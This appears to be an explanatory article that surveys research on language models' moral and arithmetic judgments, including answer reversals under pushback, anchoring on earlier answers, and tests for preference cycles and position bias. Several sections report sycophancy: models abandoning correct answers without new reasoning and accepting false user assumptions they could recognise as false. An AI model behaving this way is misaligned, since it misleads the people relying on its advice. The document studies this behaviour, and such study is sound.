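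Pushback had a much larger effect on stories near the boundary, where a model's answers were divided, than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. Averaged over ten models, the gap was 39.7 points for a fairly confident opinion and 36.5 points for a mild challenge. The difference was sharpest for Claude Sonnet 5, which the opinion moved by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its answers had been divided and by 17.5 points on those where they had been unanimous.

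Such a gap would appear even if the remark pushed equally hard on every story, because weak preferences are easier to shift. For the same reason, an average over many questions can mislead the donor. Most of the 240 stories had an easy answer for most models, which pulled the averages down. A model's preference between a clinic and a library may be much weaker, so that a passing remark can decide the outcome.

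However, unanimous first answers did not guarantee stability. For the three models most swayed by opinions, stories with unanimous first answers accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. Twenty-one matching answers are also compatible with a choice probability as low as about 87%, so some of these models may have been less settled than they looked.

### When a reversal corrects a mistake

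Moral stories have no answer key, so the same researchers also used arithmetic problems about a short computer program. Six models had to say whether a number would be above or below a threshold after many rounds of calculation. On these problems, a reversal could either correct a model's answer or make it wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often rechecked its work when users pushed back. Without a remark from the user, 15% of its replies showed fresh calculation. With four of the six polite remarks, the share rose to between 70% and 91%, and most of the replies that recalculated ended with the correct answer. When the user expressed a fairly confident opinion, the model abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Both models reversed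 under pressure even though the user had supplied no new information, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6's pattern supports a justified response, because it rechecked its own work.

The moral results are slightly harder to interpret. When a model changes its verdict after "Are you sure?", the new verdict might account for a consideration the first one left out. But a verdict about a grant or a quarrel between relatives can't be checked against an outside fact, the way a prediction of a program's output can be checked by running the program.

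### How an earlier answer anchors later ones

Huang and Zhang also compared a model's second answer with one sampled independently of the first, to measure how strongly the model keeps to an earlier answer in the transcript.

One experiment used stories on which a model usually gave one verdict but sometimes gave the other, and placed the less usual verdict in the transcript as the model's earlier answer. A fresh sample would have given the usual verdict 79% of the time. With only the less usual verdict in the transcript, the models returned to the usual one about 42% of the time. When the planted answer also included a paragraph of reasoning that the model had written in support of that verdict, they returned to the usual one about 31% of the time. The user applied no pressure in any of these replays.

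Anchoring was even stronger for some models on the arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed their answers at most 1.1% of the time when asked again in the same conversation, even on the hardest problems each received. Answers to those problems in new conversations would have differed from the first answer 27% to 41% of the time.

Models that anchored on their earlier answers when unchallenged still showed little resistance to pushback. Compared with a bare verdict, a paragraph of reasoning reduced the effect of a contrary opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Padding of similar length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument gave much of the same protection. In the arithmetic task, a full correct derivation helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep correct answers under pressure, but a derivation with an error also helped it keep the wrong answer, at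 least when the user only disputed it. On new versions of the problem, the benefit of a correct derivation was no longer clear.

The model's first verdict may therefore have too much influence on the advice the donor gets. If the model picks the library only one time in four but happens to pick it at turn 1, its later answers may keep recommending it.

### Counting flips over several turns

A single remark is a mild test, since users can keep objecting. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a test that applies pressure over five turns. Its two main measures are turn of flip, which is how long a model keeps to the expected stance before first departing from it, and number of flips, which is how often it changes between keeping to the stance and departing from it. If the expected stance is clinic and a model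 answers clinic, clinic, library, clinic, clinic, it first departs at the third answer and flips twice. A model that moved to the library at the third answer and stayed there would have the same turn of flip but only one flip.

In the debate part of the test, the researchers assigned each model a side on one of 100 questions. A simulated user then four times repeated a message that said "I do not agree with your argument" and asked for the model's thoughts. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its side for an average of 0.83 turns and flipped 2.63 times. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B lasted 4.90 turns and flipped 0.02 times, and OpenAI's o3-mini lasted 4.97 turns. All 17 models in the study are now old.

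The repeated message contains no argument, so it gives the model no good reason to change its position. But the model was assigned its side and might not have chosen it, so a reversal could mean either that it gave in to the user or that it stopped following the instruction and returned to its own view. The score also counts a neutral answer as a departure. A separate part of the test, on questions with false assumptions, gives firmer evidence of sycophancy, because models accepted some assumptions that they could identify as false. When models had failed to challenge an assumption, the researchers asked them directly whether it was true. The models correctly said it was false in 51% to 75% of these cases, depending on which one was tested.

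Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that counting flips treats a justified revision as a failure. To show this, they applied SYCON Bench's judging method to 55 conversations in which the user presented valid new evidence partway through. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its position in 25 of them. The researchers' automated judge, which read each conversation as a whole, passed 14 of those 25 because the model had revised its view correctly, and failed the other 11 for faults unrelated to the change. It also found fault with nine conversations in which the model never flipped but still accommodated the user.

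The objection is right about flip counts in general, but it is weaker against the original debate test, where the user never gave a valid reason to change. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge using the method on scenarios it was not built for. The objection applies fully when a donor counts reversals in an ordinary conversation, which contains both evidence and pressure.

In their own test, a simulated user adapts to the model's replies over five messages, and a judge separately scores whether the model resisted empty pressure and whether it updated on good evidence. Across eight models from 2026, the judge found that models gave way to pressure in an average of 33% of the sycophancy scenarios, with a range from 14% to 46%. It never found a model refusing to update when the evidence required it. Of the sycophancy failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, where a single-turn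 test would have missed them. The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

Judges can also add random variation. When the same team repeated an older test called SycEval, GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 exchanges as reversals in correctness, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, grading the same answers, flagged 40. Some recorded reversals may therefore be mistakes by the judge.

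### Debates between models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models debate 1,000 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. The two models gave their verdicts simultaneously. If the verdicts differed, each model read the other's verdict and explanation and tried again, for up to four rounds.

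| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Changed first verdict, as a share of all dilemmas | Still disagreed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

A model could change its verdict only after a disagreement, so the percentages understate how one-sided the debates were. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first, Gemini changed its verdict about 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1%.

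When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was less stubborn than these figures suggest. If Claude went first and GPT-4.1 read its verdict before answering, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. With the order reversed, they agreed only 40% of the time. This is lower than the 66% they reached without seeing each other's answers, so Claude may sometimes have moved away from a verdict it had just read. Gemini, like GPT-4.1, usually agreed with the model that answered before it.

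The researchers summarised these patterns with a statistical model of each verdict's odds. For GPT-4.1, having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds of giving it again by 8.3, and seeing another participant give a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds of giving that verdict by 9.2. The corresponding figures were 4.4 and 1.03 for Claude, and 2.8 and 5.2 for Gemini. GPT-4.1 therefore tends to stick with the first verdict it encounters, whether its own or another participant's. This resembles the anchoring that Huang and Zhang found with planted answers.

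Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, so any particular reversal may have been chance. Chance may explain most of GPT-4.1's few changes, but it cannot easily explain why Gemini changed 41.2% of its verdicts and GPT-4.1 only 0.6% in the same debates. Llama 3.1 8B, tested separately, looks more erratic. It changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model, yet 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement.

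A model that changes its verdict in a single debate may be justified, because the other model may have made a good point. The values the models cited also became more similar in debates that reached agreement, as expected if they were adopting each other's arguments. But good arguments alone would not explain the effect of speaking order. In three-way debates, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with the narrator cleared of blame when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Speaking order has no bearing on who was at fault, so at least some of these verdicts were context-dependent.

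### Evidence of stability

Some models barely moved in the experiment with one line of pushback. Claude Opus 5 showed no measurable shift after a contrary opinion, even on stories where its own answers were divided. GPT-6 Astra abandoned its usual verdict twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?" These results rule out strong sycophancy in response to a single remark, but not under longer pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues found sycophancy failures of some kind in 27.4% of GPT-6 Astra's conversations, though their judge also penalised unearned praise and one-sided treatment of evidence.

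Private reasoning may contribute to GPT-6 Astra's stability. Huang and Zhang normally included the private reasoning behind the model's first answer in each replay. When they removed it for the six stories where the model was least certain, the model reversed its answer eight times in 360 replays with pushback, compared with none when the reasoning was included. This is weak evidence at most, since the eight reversals came from only three stories.

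Simulated people have also shown little drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) used three models to play about 1,200 people whose backgrounds and values came from an international survey. The characters discussed topics such as retirement ages and university fees in roughly 4,000 conversations, carrying a summary of earlier discussions into later ones. Only 2% to 7% of them drifted substantially from the values they had first expressed, but more than half never expressed their assigned values. The low drift is therefore evidence that repeated conversation did not move the models far, but not that they had adopted their characters' values and kept them, since many characters may have expressed the model's usual outlook throughout.

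In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models a series of questions in one continuous session about two patients who needed the same scarce treatment, one of whom had a habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. The models held that patient responsible for the habit about as much as people did, but they usually chose to allocate the treatment at random, whereas most people gave it to the other patient. The researchers then asked each question on its own, and they report that the results were "qualitatively unchanged".

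The overall pattern therefore did not depend on the models seeing their earlier answers. Individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Within each condition, the typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of ten runs, depending on the question, so ratings varied somewhat at random even where the averages were steady.

### Why these reversals do not establish cycles

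All of these experiments follow single judgments over time or across contexts, so they can detect reversals but not preference cycles. Most offered two sides of one question, which form only one pair. The Reddit debates allowed five verdicts, but the models picked one from the whole list and never compared the verdicts two at a time. A model as steady as GPT-6 Astra could therefore still have a preference cycle that tests of this kind would not reveal.

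## How to tell a cycle from random variation

Finding a preference cycle requires answers about all three pairs. Because a model's answers vary at random, they can form a cycle even when the model has no cyclic preference. Suppose a chooser flips a coin for each pair of the donor's grants. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight equally likely patterns. Six fit a ranking and two are cycles, one in each direction, so the chooser produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

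A stable ranking lowers this figure less than one might expect. Suppose a model ranks the clinic above the library and the library above the park. In separate conversations, it picks the clinic over the library 70% of the time, the library over the park 70% of the time, and the clinic over the park 80% of the time. The two ways to get a cycle are:

clinic over library, library over park, park over clinic: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098

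library over clinic, park over library, clinic over park: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072

Together they come to 17%. A donor who asks each question once will therefore see a cycle about one time in six.

For this reason, a raw count of cycles is weak evidence that a judge's underlying preferences are cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when these models act as judges. If a judge follows a ranking with the same probability q on every pair, it produces cycles at a rate of q(1 − q). A judge with a transitive ranking would therefore match GPT-4o's rate if it departed from that ranking in 5% of its judgments, and Gemini 2.5's rate if it did so in 19%.

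Repeating each question reduces the number of chance cycles if the model has a clear preference on each pair. When the donor asks about each pair five times and takes the majority answer, the model with the stable ranking produces a cycle 6.6% of the time instead of 17%. With 21 repetitions, this falls to about 0.2%. But the model that picks at random still produces a cycle 25% of the time, however often the donor asks. Since a forced choice rules out ties, some cycles will come from models with no preference.

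### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Decision theorists deal with this problem by stating transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the model picks A over B. There are three common conditions, and each must hold however one assigns the labels A, B and C to the options:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.
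- Strong stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).
- The triangle condition: P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

The weak condition requires the model's majority choices to fit a single ranking, and a majority of 51% counts the same as one of 100%. The strong condition adds that if A ranks above B and B above C, the model should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C.

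The triangle condition applies to random utility models, in which the chooser draws a ranking from a fixed probability distribution for each choice. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate it with a student who repeatedly asks his advisor to choose between two of three meeting places. She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday, and each of these is transitive. Over the three days, her preferences seem cyclic because she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

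Another advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. She cannot be choosing by distance, even though her usual choices form a consistent ranking. If A were nearer than B on 90% of days and B nearer than C on 90%, both would be true on at least 80% of days, so she would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The triangle condition expresses this limit for any chooser who draws from a set of rankings.

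| P(A,B), P(B,C), P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Triangle (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | Passes | Passes | Passes (0.6) |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | Passes | Fails | Passes (0.8) |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Passes | Fails | Fails (1.1) |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Passes (1.0) |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails (1.7) |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Passes | Passes | Passes (0.5) |

A model that fails only the weak and strong conditions may have a ranking that changes from one occasion to the next. A model that passes the weak condition but fails the triangle condition may have a fixed ranking and make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. A model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is the best candidate for a preference cycle, because neither explanation fits. Passing the tests does not show that a model has preferences, since a model that answers at random passes all of them.

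### What scoring models assume

Researchers often skip these conditions and fit a scoring model instead. In the Bradley–Terry model, if s is an option's score,

P(A,B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

With scores of 2 for the clinic, 1 for the library and 0 for the park, the model picks the clinic over the library 73% of the time, the library over the park 73% of the time, and the clinic over the park 88% of the time. The formula for these percentages is the same as softmax with two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1.

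The Thurstone model treats an option's utility as a fixed average, μ, plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the noise is independent for each option,

P(A,B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With the same three scores and a standard deviation of 1 for every option, the probabilities are 76%, 76% and 92%.

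The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and Thurstone's model does so when the noise is equally large for every option. With unequal noise, Thurstone's model may satisfy only weak stochastic transitivity. Anyone who fits either model therefore assumes that the options have a ranking and that every inconsistency is random error. Testing this assumption requires comparing the fitted probabilities with the observed ones. Suppose a language model picks the clinic over the library, the library over the park, and the park over the clinic, each 90% of the time. The three grants win equally often overall, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal and predict 50% for every pair. A donor who looked only at these scores would miss the cycle and conclude that the language model had no preference between any two grants.

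*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether one score per option, plus noise, can explain models' choices. The researchers measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated how far they would depart if this explanation were true. They estimated from the data how a gap in scores translates into a probability of winning, rather than assuming the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone formula. On every dataset, every model departed from the condition by more than this kind of noise could explain. This is good evidence against a single set of scores with the same kind of noise for every option. It is weaker evidence of cycles, because a model that chooses A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with probability 0.6 violates the strong condition but still fits the ranking A, B, C.

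### Cycles from the order of the options

Position bias, a tendency to pick the first or second option shown regardless of its content, can cause a cycle without any randomness. If the donor asks "clinic or library?", "library or park?" and "park or clinic?", a model that always picks the first option will choose the clinic, then the library, then the park. If the donor lists the grants alphabetically every time, the same model will seem to have a transitive ranking.

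A milder bias toward the first option can hide a real ranking. Suppose the Bradley–Terry scores are 0.4 for the clinic, 0.2 for the library and 0 for the park, and that an option's score rises by 1 when it is listed first.

| How the donor asks | Clinic over library | Library over park | Clinic over park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or library, library or park, park or clinic | 77% | 77% | 35% |
| Library or clinic, park or library, clinic or park | 31% | 31% | 80% |
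| Average of the two | 54% | 54% | 58% |

The answers to the first set of questions fail all three conditions. More repetitions would only make the donor more confident that the cycle is real. Swapping the options in each question produces a cycle in the opposite direction, and averaging the two versions recovers the correct ranking.

Models often favour an option because of its position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that all but one of the open-weight models tested favoured the first option to some degree, and corrected for this before estimating their preferences. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimates a model's error rate without an answer key by presenting each pair in both orders. If errors are independent and equally likely in either order, the two answers disagree 2e(1 − e) of the time,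 where e is the error rate, so disagreement on 18% of pairs implies an error rate of 10%. If the order affects the error rate, Li's method requires repeated comparisons rather than one answer in each order.

### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to moral choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values behind moral judgments: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each principle had six one-sentence violations, grouped into six blocks by people's ratings of their severity. One block included a woman swerving to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

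The models saw two violations at a time and answered "1" or "2" to say which was morally worse. Each of the five models judged all 21 pairs of the seven principles in every severity block, once in each presentation order, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, before the software drew a token. They therefore did not need to repeat any question, and random sampling cannot have caused the cycles they found.

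A set of options fitted a single ranking weakly if the model's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and firmly if the model also followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. The set fitted a mixture if some random utility model could produce its choice probabilities. For more than five options, satisfying the triangle condition does not guarantee that such a model exists, so a computer searched for a weighted mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that gave exactly the observed probabilities.

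| Model | Fitted one ranking weakly | Fitted one ranking firmly | Fitted a mixture of rankings | Blocks with the same result in both presentation orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
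| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Thirty-six out of 60 is far better than chance. If the majority choice on each pair were random, only 0.24% of sets would fit a ranking. The 24 failures also vary in importance, because the weak test counts even the smallest majority as a preference. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 51% of the time, fails the test although it is close to indifferent.

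A model can also fail the mixture test because of a small irregularity. A model that always picks A over B and B over C, and picks A over C 95% of the time, scores 1.05 on the triangle condition and fails. Llama 4's only firm set failed the mixture test, so the low total of 13 does not mean the other 47 sets were chaotic.

The effect of presentation order is more troubling. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or changed which triples violated transitivity. In the fifth severity block, Llama 4 ranked the principles sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty. When the researchers swapped the two violations in each question, its ranking was loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity. The model changed its choice on 20 of the 21 pairs, so its choices depended almost entirely on the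 positions of the options. Both sets of answers still count among the 36 that fit a ranking.

In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a single cycle, which involved the same three violations for both models and in both presentation orders: a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. These cycles are harder to attribute to position bias, which should have reversed them when the options changed places. They are the study's best candidates for real preference cycles, though the choices behind them may have been close to even.

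### How averaging creates a ranking

Studies of models' moral views often combine answers to many questions before looking for a pattern. To test the effect of combining answers, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models then satisfied both the weak condition and the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Most people in an earlier study also ranked those principles first and last. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages, although it had not passed on any individual set.

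The position-bias example shows how this can happen. One way of asking gave probabilities of 77%, 77% and 35%, and the other gave 31%, 31% and 80%. Each is a cycle, yet they average to 54%, 54% and 58%, which fits a ranking. Averaging can never turn passes on the mixture test into a failure, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. Under the weak condition, however, averaging can either hide a cycle or create one. In the paper's example of a created cycle, the choice probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but their average, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, is a cycle.

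Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact and report that the average rankings matched no individual set. Their detailed results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2, whose average ranking is identical to the one it gave in both versions of the fourth severity block. GPT-5.2 did give different rankings, though, in the other blocks where its answers fitted a ranking.

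Averaging across the two presentation orders is useful because it can cancel position bias. Averaging across severity blocks is harder to defend as a way to find a model's moral ranking, because each block describes different acts. People rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations in every block, so the shared ranking may show only that the models, like people, rate whipping a pony as worse than celebrating with the opposing team. This problem does not affect the tests on individual sets, which check only whether the model ranked seven particular acts, not why.

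### Answers without reasoning

The probabilities in this study come from the first token of the answer, before a model has written any reasoning. The researchers turned reasoning off for the commercial models and left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide token probabilities. For every model, "1" and "2" together received at least 98% of the probability on average, so other answers were unlikely. But a model may answer differently if it reasons first, and users increasingly rely on models that do.

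Earlier findings disagree about the effect of reasoning. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues found that models that used additional reasoning tokens complied substantially better with the four conditions for expected utility. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found more cycles when judges compared answers with written reasoning than without it, even though reasoning made their judgments more accurate. Researchers who test reasoning models also face the sampling problem again, so they have to ask each question many times to estimate each choice probability.

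### Gambles, in models and in people

Models did better in the earlier test by Song and colleagues, which used gambles such as a 7/24 chance of winning $25.43. Ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models chose between pairs from five sets of five gambles. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and six formats, with ten random seeds, giving 60,000 choices. For each model, gamble set and format, they calculated one Bayes factor for the mixture model and one for the weak condition. Each compared how well the data fit that form of transitivity with how well they fit a model that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten in tests of the mixture model and one in a test of the weak condition.

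All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, although the other formats described the same gambles.

The low failure rate is partly due to the design. The researchers combined the two presentation orders before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have chosen each gamble in a pair exactly 50% of the time, which is consistent with a mixture of rankings. A model can also avoid cycles among gambles by always choosing the larger prize, but there is no rule this simple for ranking moral violations.

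The gambles come from research on people, including a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky that many later studies cite as proof that people have cyclic preferences. Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that only one of the eight made choices that differed from a mixture of rankings by more than chance could easily explain.

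They then ran their own experiment with 18 unselected people. Each person chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles, with unrelated gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Of the 54 resulting datasets, two violated the mixture model significantly, which is about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. Both came from the same person, though, so that person may have been a real exception.

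The experiment also shows why counting cycles is misleading. The two datasets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cycles, but 12 of the others contained more than 29. Many weak preferences can create more cycles than one firm violation. The count also depends on where an error occurs. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers higher numbers to lower ones among options numbered 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100.

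People's moral choices also look transitive when the test allows for chance. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) found that the choices of all 28 participants fitted both a single ranking with errors and a mixture of rankings. A version that allowed only rare errors fitted poorly, so people did not apply a ranking consistently. These results are not directly comparable with the 36 and 13 sets out of 60 for language models, because the human test rejects transitivity only when the violation is too large to be sampling error, while the test on models used exact probabilities and counted almost any violation. Some of the sets that failed the test on models would probably have passed the human test.

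### Asking all three pairs in one conversation

No published study appears to have asked a model about all three pairs within one conversation and tested the answers for cycles. Song and colleagues kept every trial separate and suggest that future work test choices across a history. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies cycles in models that judge other models' answers, also used single-turn comparisons and leaves longer dialogues to future work. Tests in fresh conversations show whether a model's dispositions are cyclic when it cannot see its other answers, but they do not directly measure how often a donor who asks three questions in a row will get a cycle.

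The two rates could differ greatly. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed "Yes" or "No" in the transcript as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about the same subject. Across 22 open-weight models, the planted answer shifted the next one. A planted "Yes" made the next answer more likely to be "Yes" for some pairs of questions and "No" for others. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model used its earlier answer.

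Suppose a model has no preference among the three grants when asked in fresh conversations, but within a single conversation it tends to favor grants it has already chosen. After picking the clinic over the library and the library over the park, it will tend to pick the clinic over the park, and the donor will see a consistent ranking. If it instead favors grants it has not yet chosen, it will tend to pick the park and complete a cycle. Seeing earlier answers may make consistency more likely overall. *CAPE* (2025), which gave models personality questionnaires, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered more consistently when it could see more of its previous answers, but this did not guarantee logical consistency.

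A direct test would be to run the whole three-question conversation many times. The questions can come in six orders, and each question can list either option first, which makes 48 versions. Researchers could then compare the share of conversations that contain a cycle with the share they would expect if each question were asked in a fresh conversation. For a model with choice probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, that baseline is 17%. A much higher rate would mean that the conversation itself was producing cycles, and a much lower one would mean that the model was using its earlier answers to avoid them.

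## Why a language model might have cyclic preferences

Suppose the donor has ruled out chance and position bias, and the model still picks the clinic over the library, the library over the park and the park over the clinic. This could happen in at least three ways. The model may have several rankings and use different ones for different questions. It may compare the grants one attribute at a time. Or it may be predicting what a chooser would say instead of choosing.

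### Several rankings in one model

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a group can vote in a cycle even when every member has a transitive ranking. The standard example needs only three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinic | Library | Park |
| 2 | Library | Park | Clinic |
| 3 | Park | Clinic | Library |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the clinic to the library, voters 1 and 2 prefer the library to the park, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the park to the clinic. Every grant loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

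A language model could resemble this electorate. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young point out that models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many raters. They suggest that a model may therefore contain several transitive rankings, a "parliament of thoughts", and use one of them to answer each question. If it used each of Condorcet's three rankings a third of the time, it would make each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time.

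The researchers asked seven open-weight models four kinds of question: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each kind had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs, and the models judged every pair in four wordings and both orders. A single set of scores with uniform noise could not explain their choices. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such scores also failed to explain the choices when the researchers analysed one wording and one order at a time, so the result did not come from pooling different prompts.

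To look for several rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(i,j) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × exp(θ_ik) / (exp(θ_ik) + exp(θ_jk))]

The sum runs over the rankings. The model uses ranking k with probability π_k. It then chooses by coin flip with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores, θ. Suppose Condorcet's three rankings have equal weights, scores of 2, 1 and 0 in each, and no coin flips. The probability of picking the clinic over the library is then the average of 0.73, 0.12 and 0.73, or about 0.53. The other two choices in the cycle have the same probability, so the model has a weak cycle. Wider gaps between the scores strengthen the cycle, moving all three probabilities toward a limit of two-thirds.

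The researchers summarised each fit with an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), where π_k is the weight on ranking k. This number is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally. Each fit could use at most five rankings.

| Model | Effective rankings, moral dilemmas | Effective rankings, city populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
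| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (unreliable fit) | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For comparison, many people's pooled answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.57. The main human ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's only ranking resembles the main human one.

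Some of the rankings behind the moral choices could reflect confusion, which is a reason not to read these numbers as counts of value systems. Questions about city size have right answers, yet in the city column OLMo 3 7B appears to have nearly five rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third in two of its city rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

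Gemma 4 31B is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The fit gives it one ranking of the moral dilemmas, but its choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single noisy ranking allows. The median excess was 0.033, larger than the 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B, which the fit gives almost four rankings. If Gemma does have only one ranking, something else is causing the excess.

### Why a better fit can still be a poor one

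The researchers also hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved most on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But a mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting well. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce their models' moral choices, and found that one could for only 13 of 60 sets.

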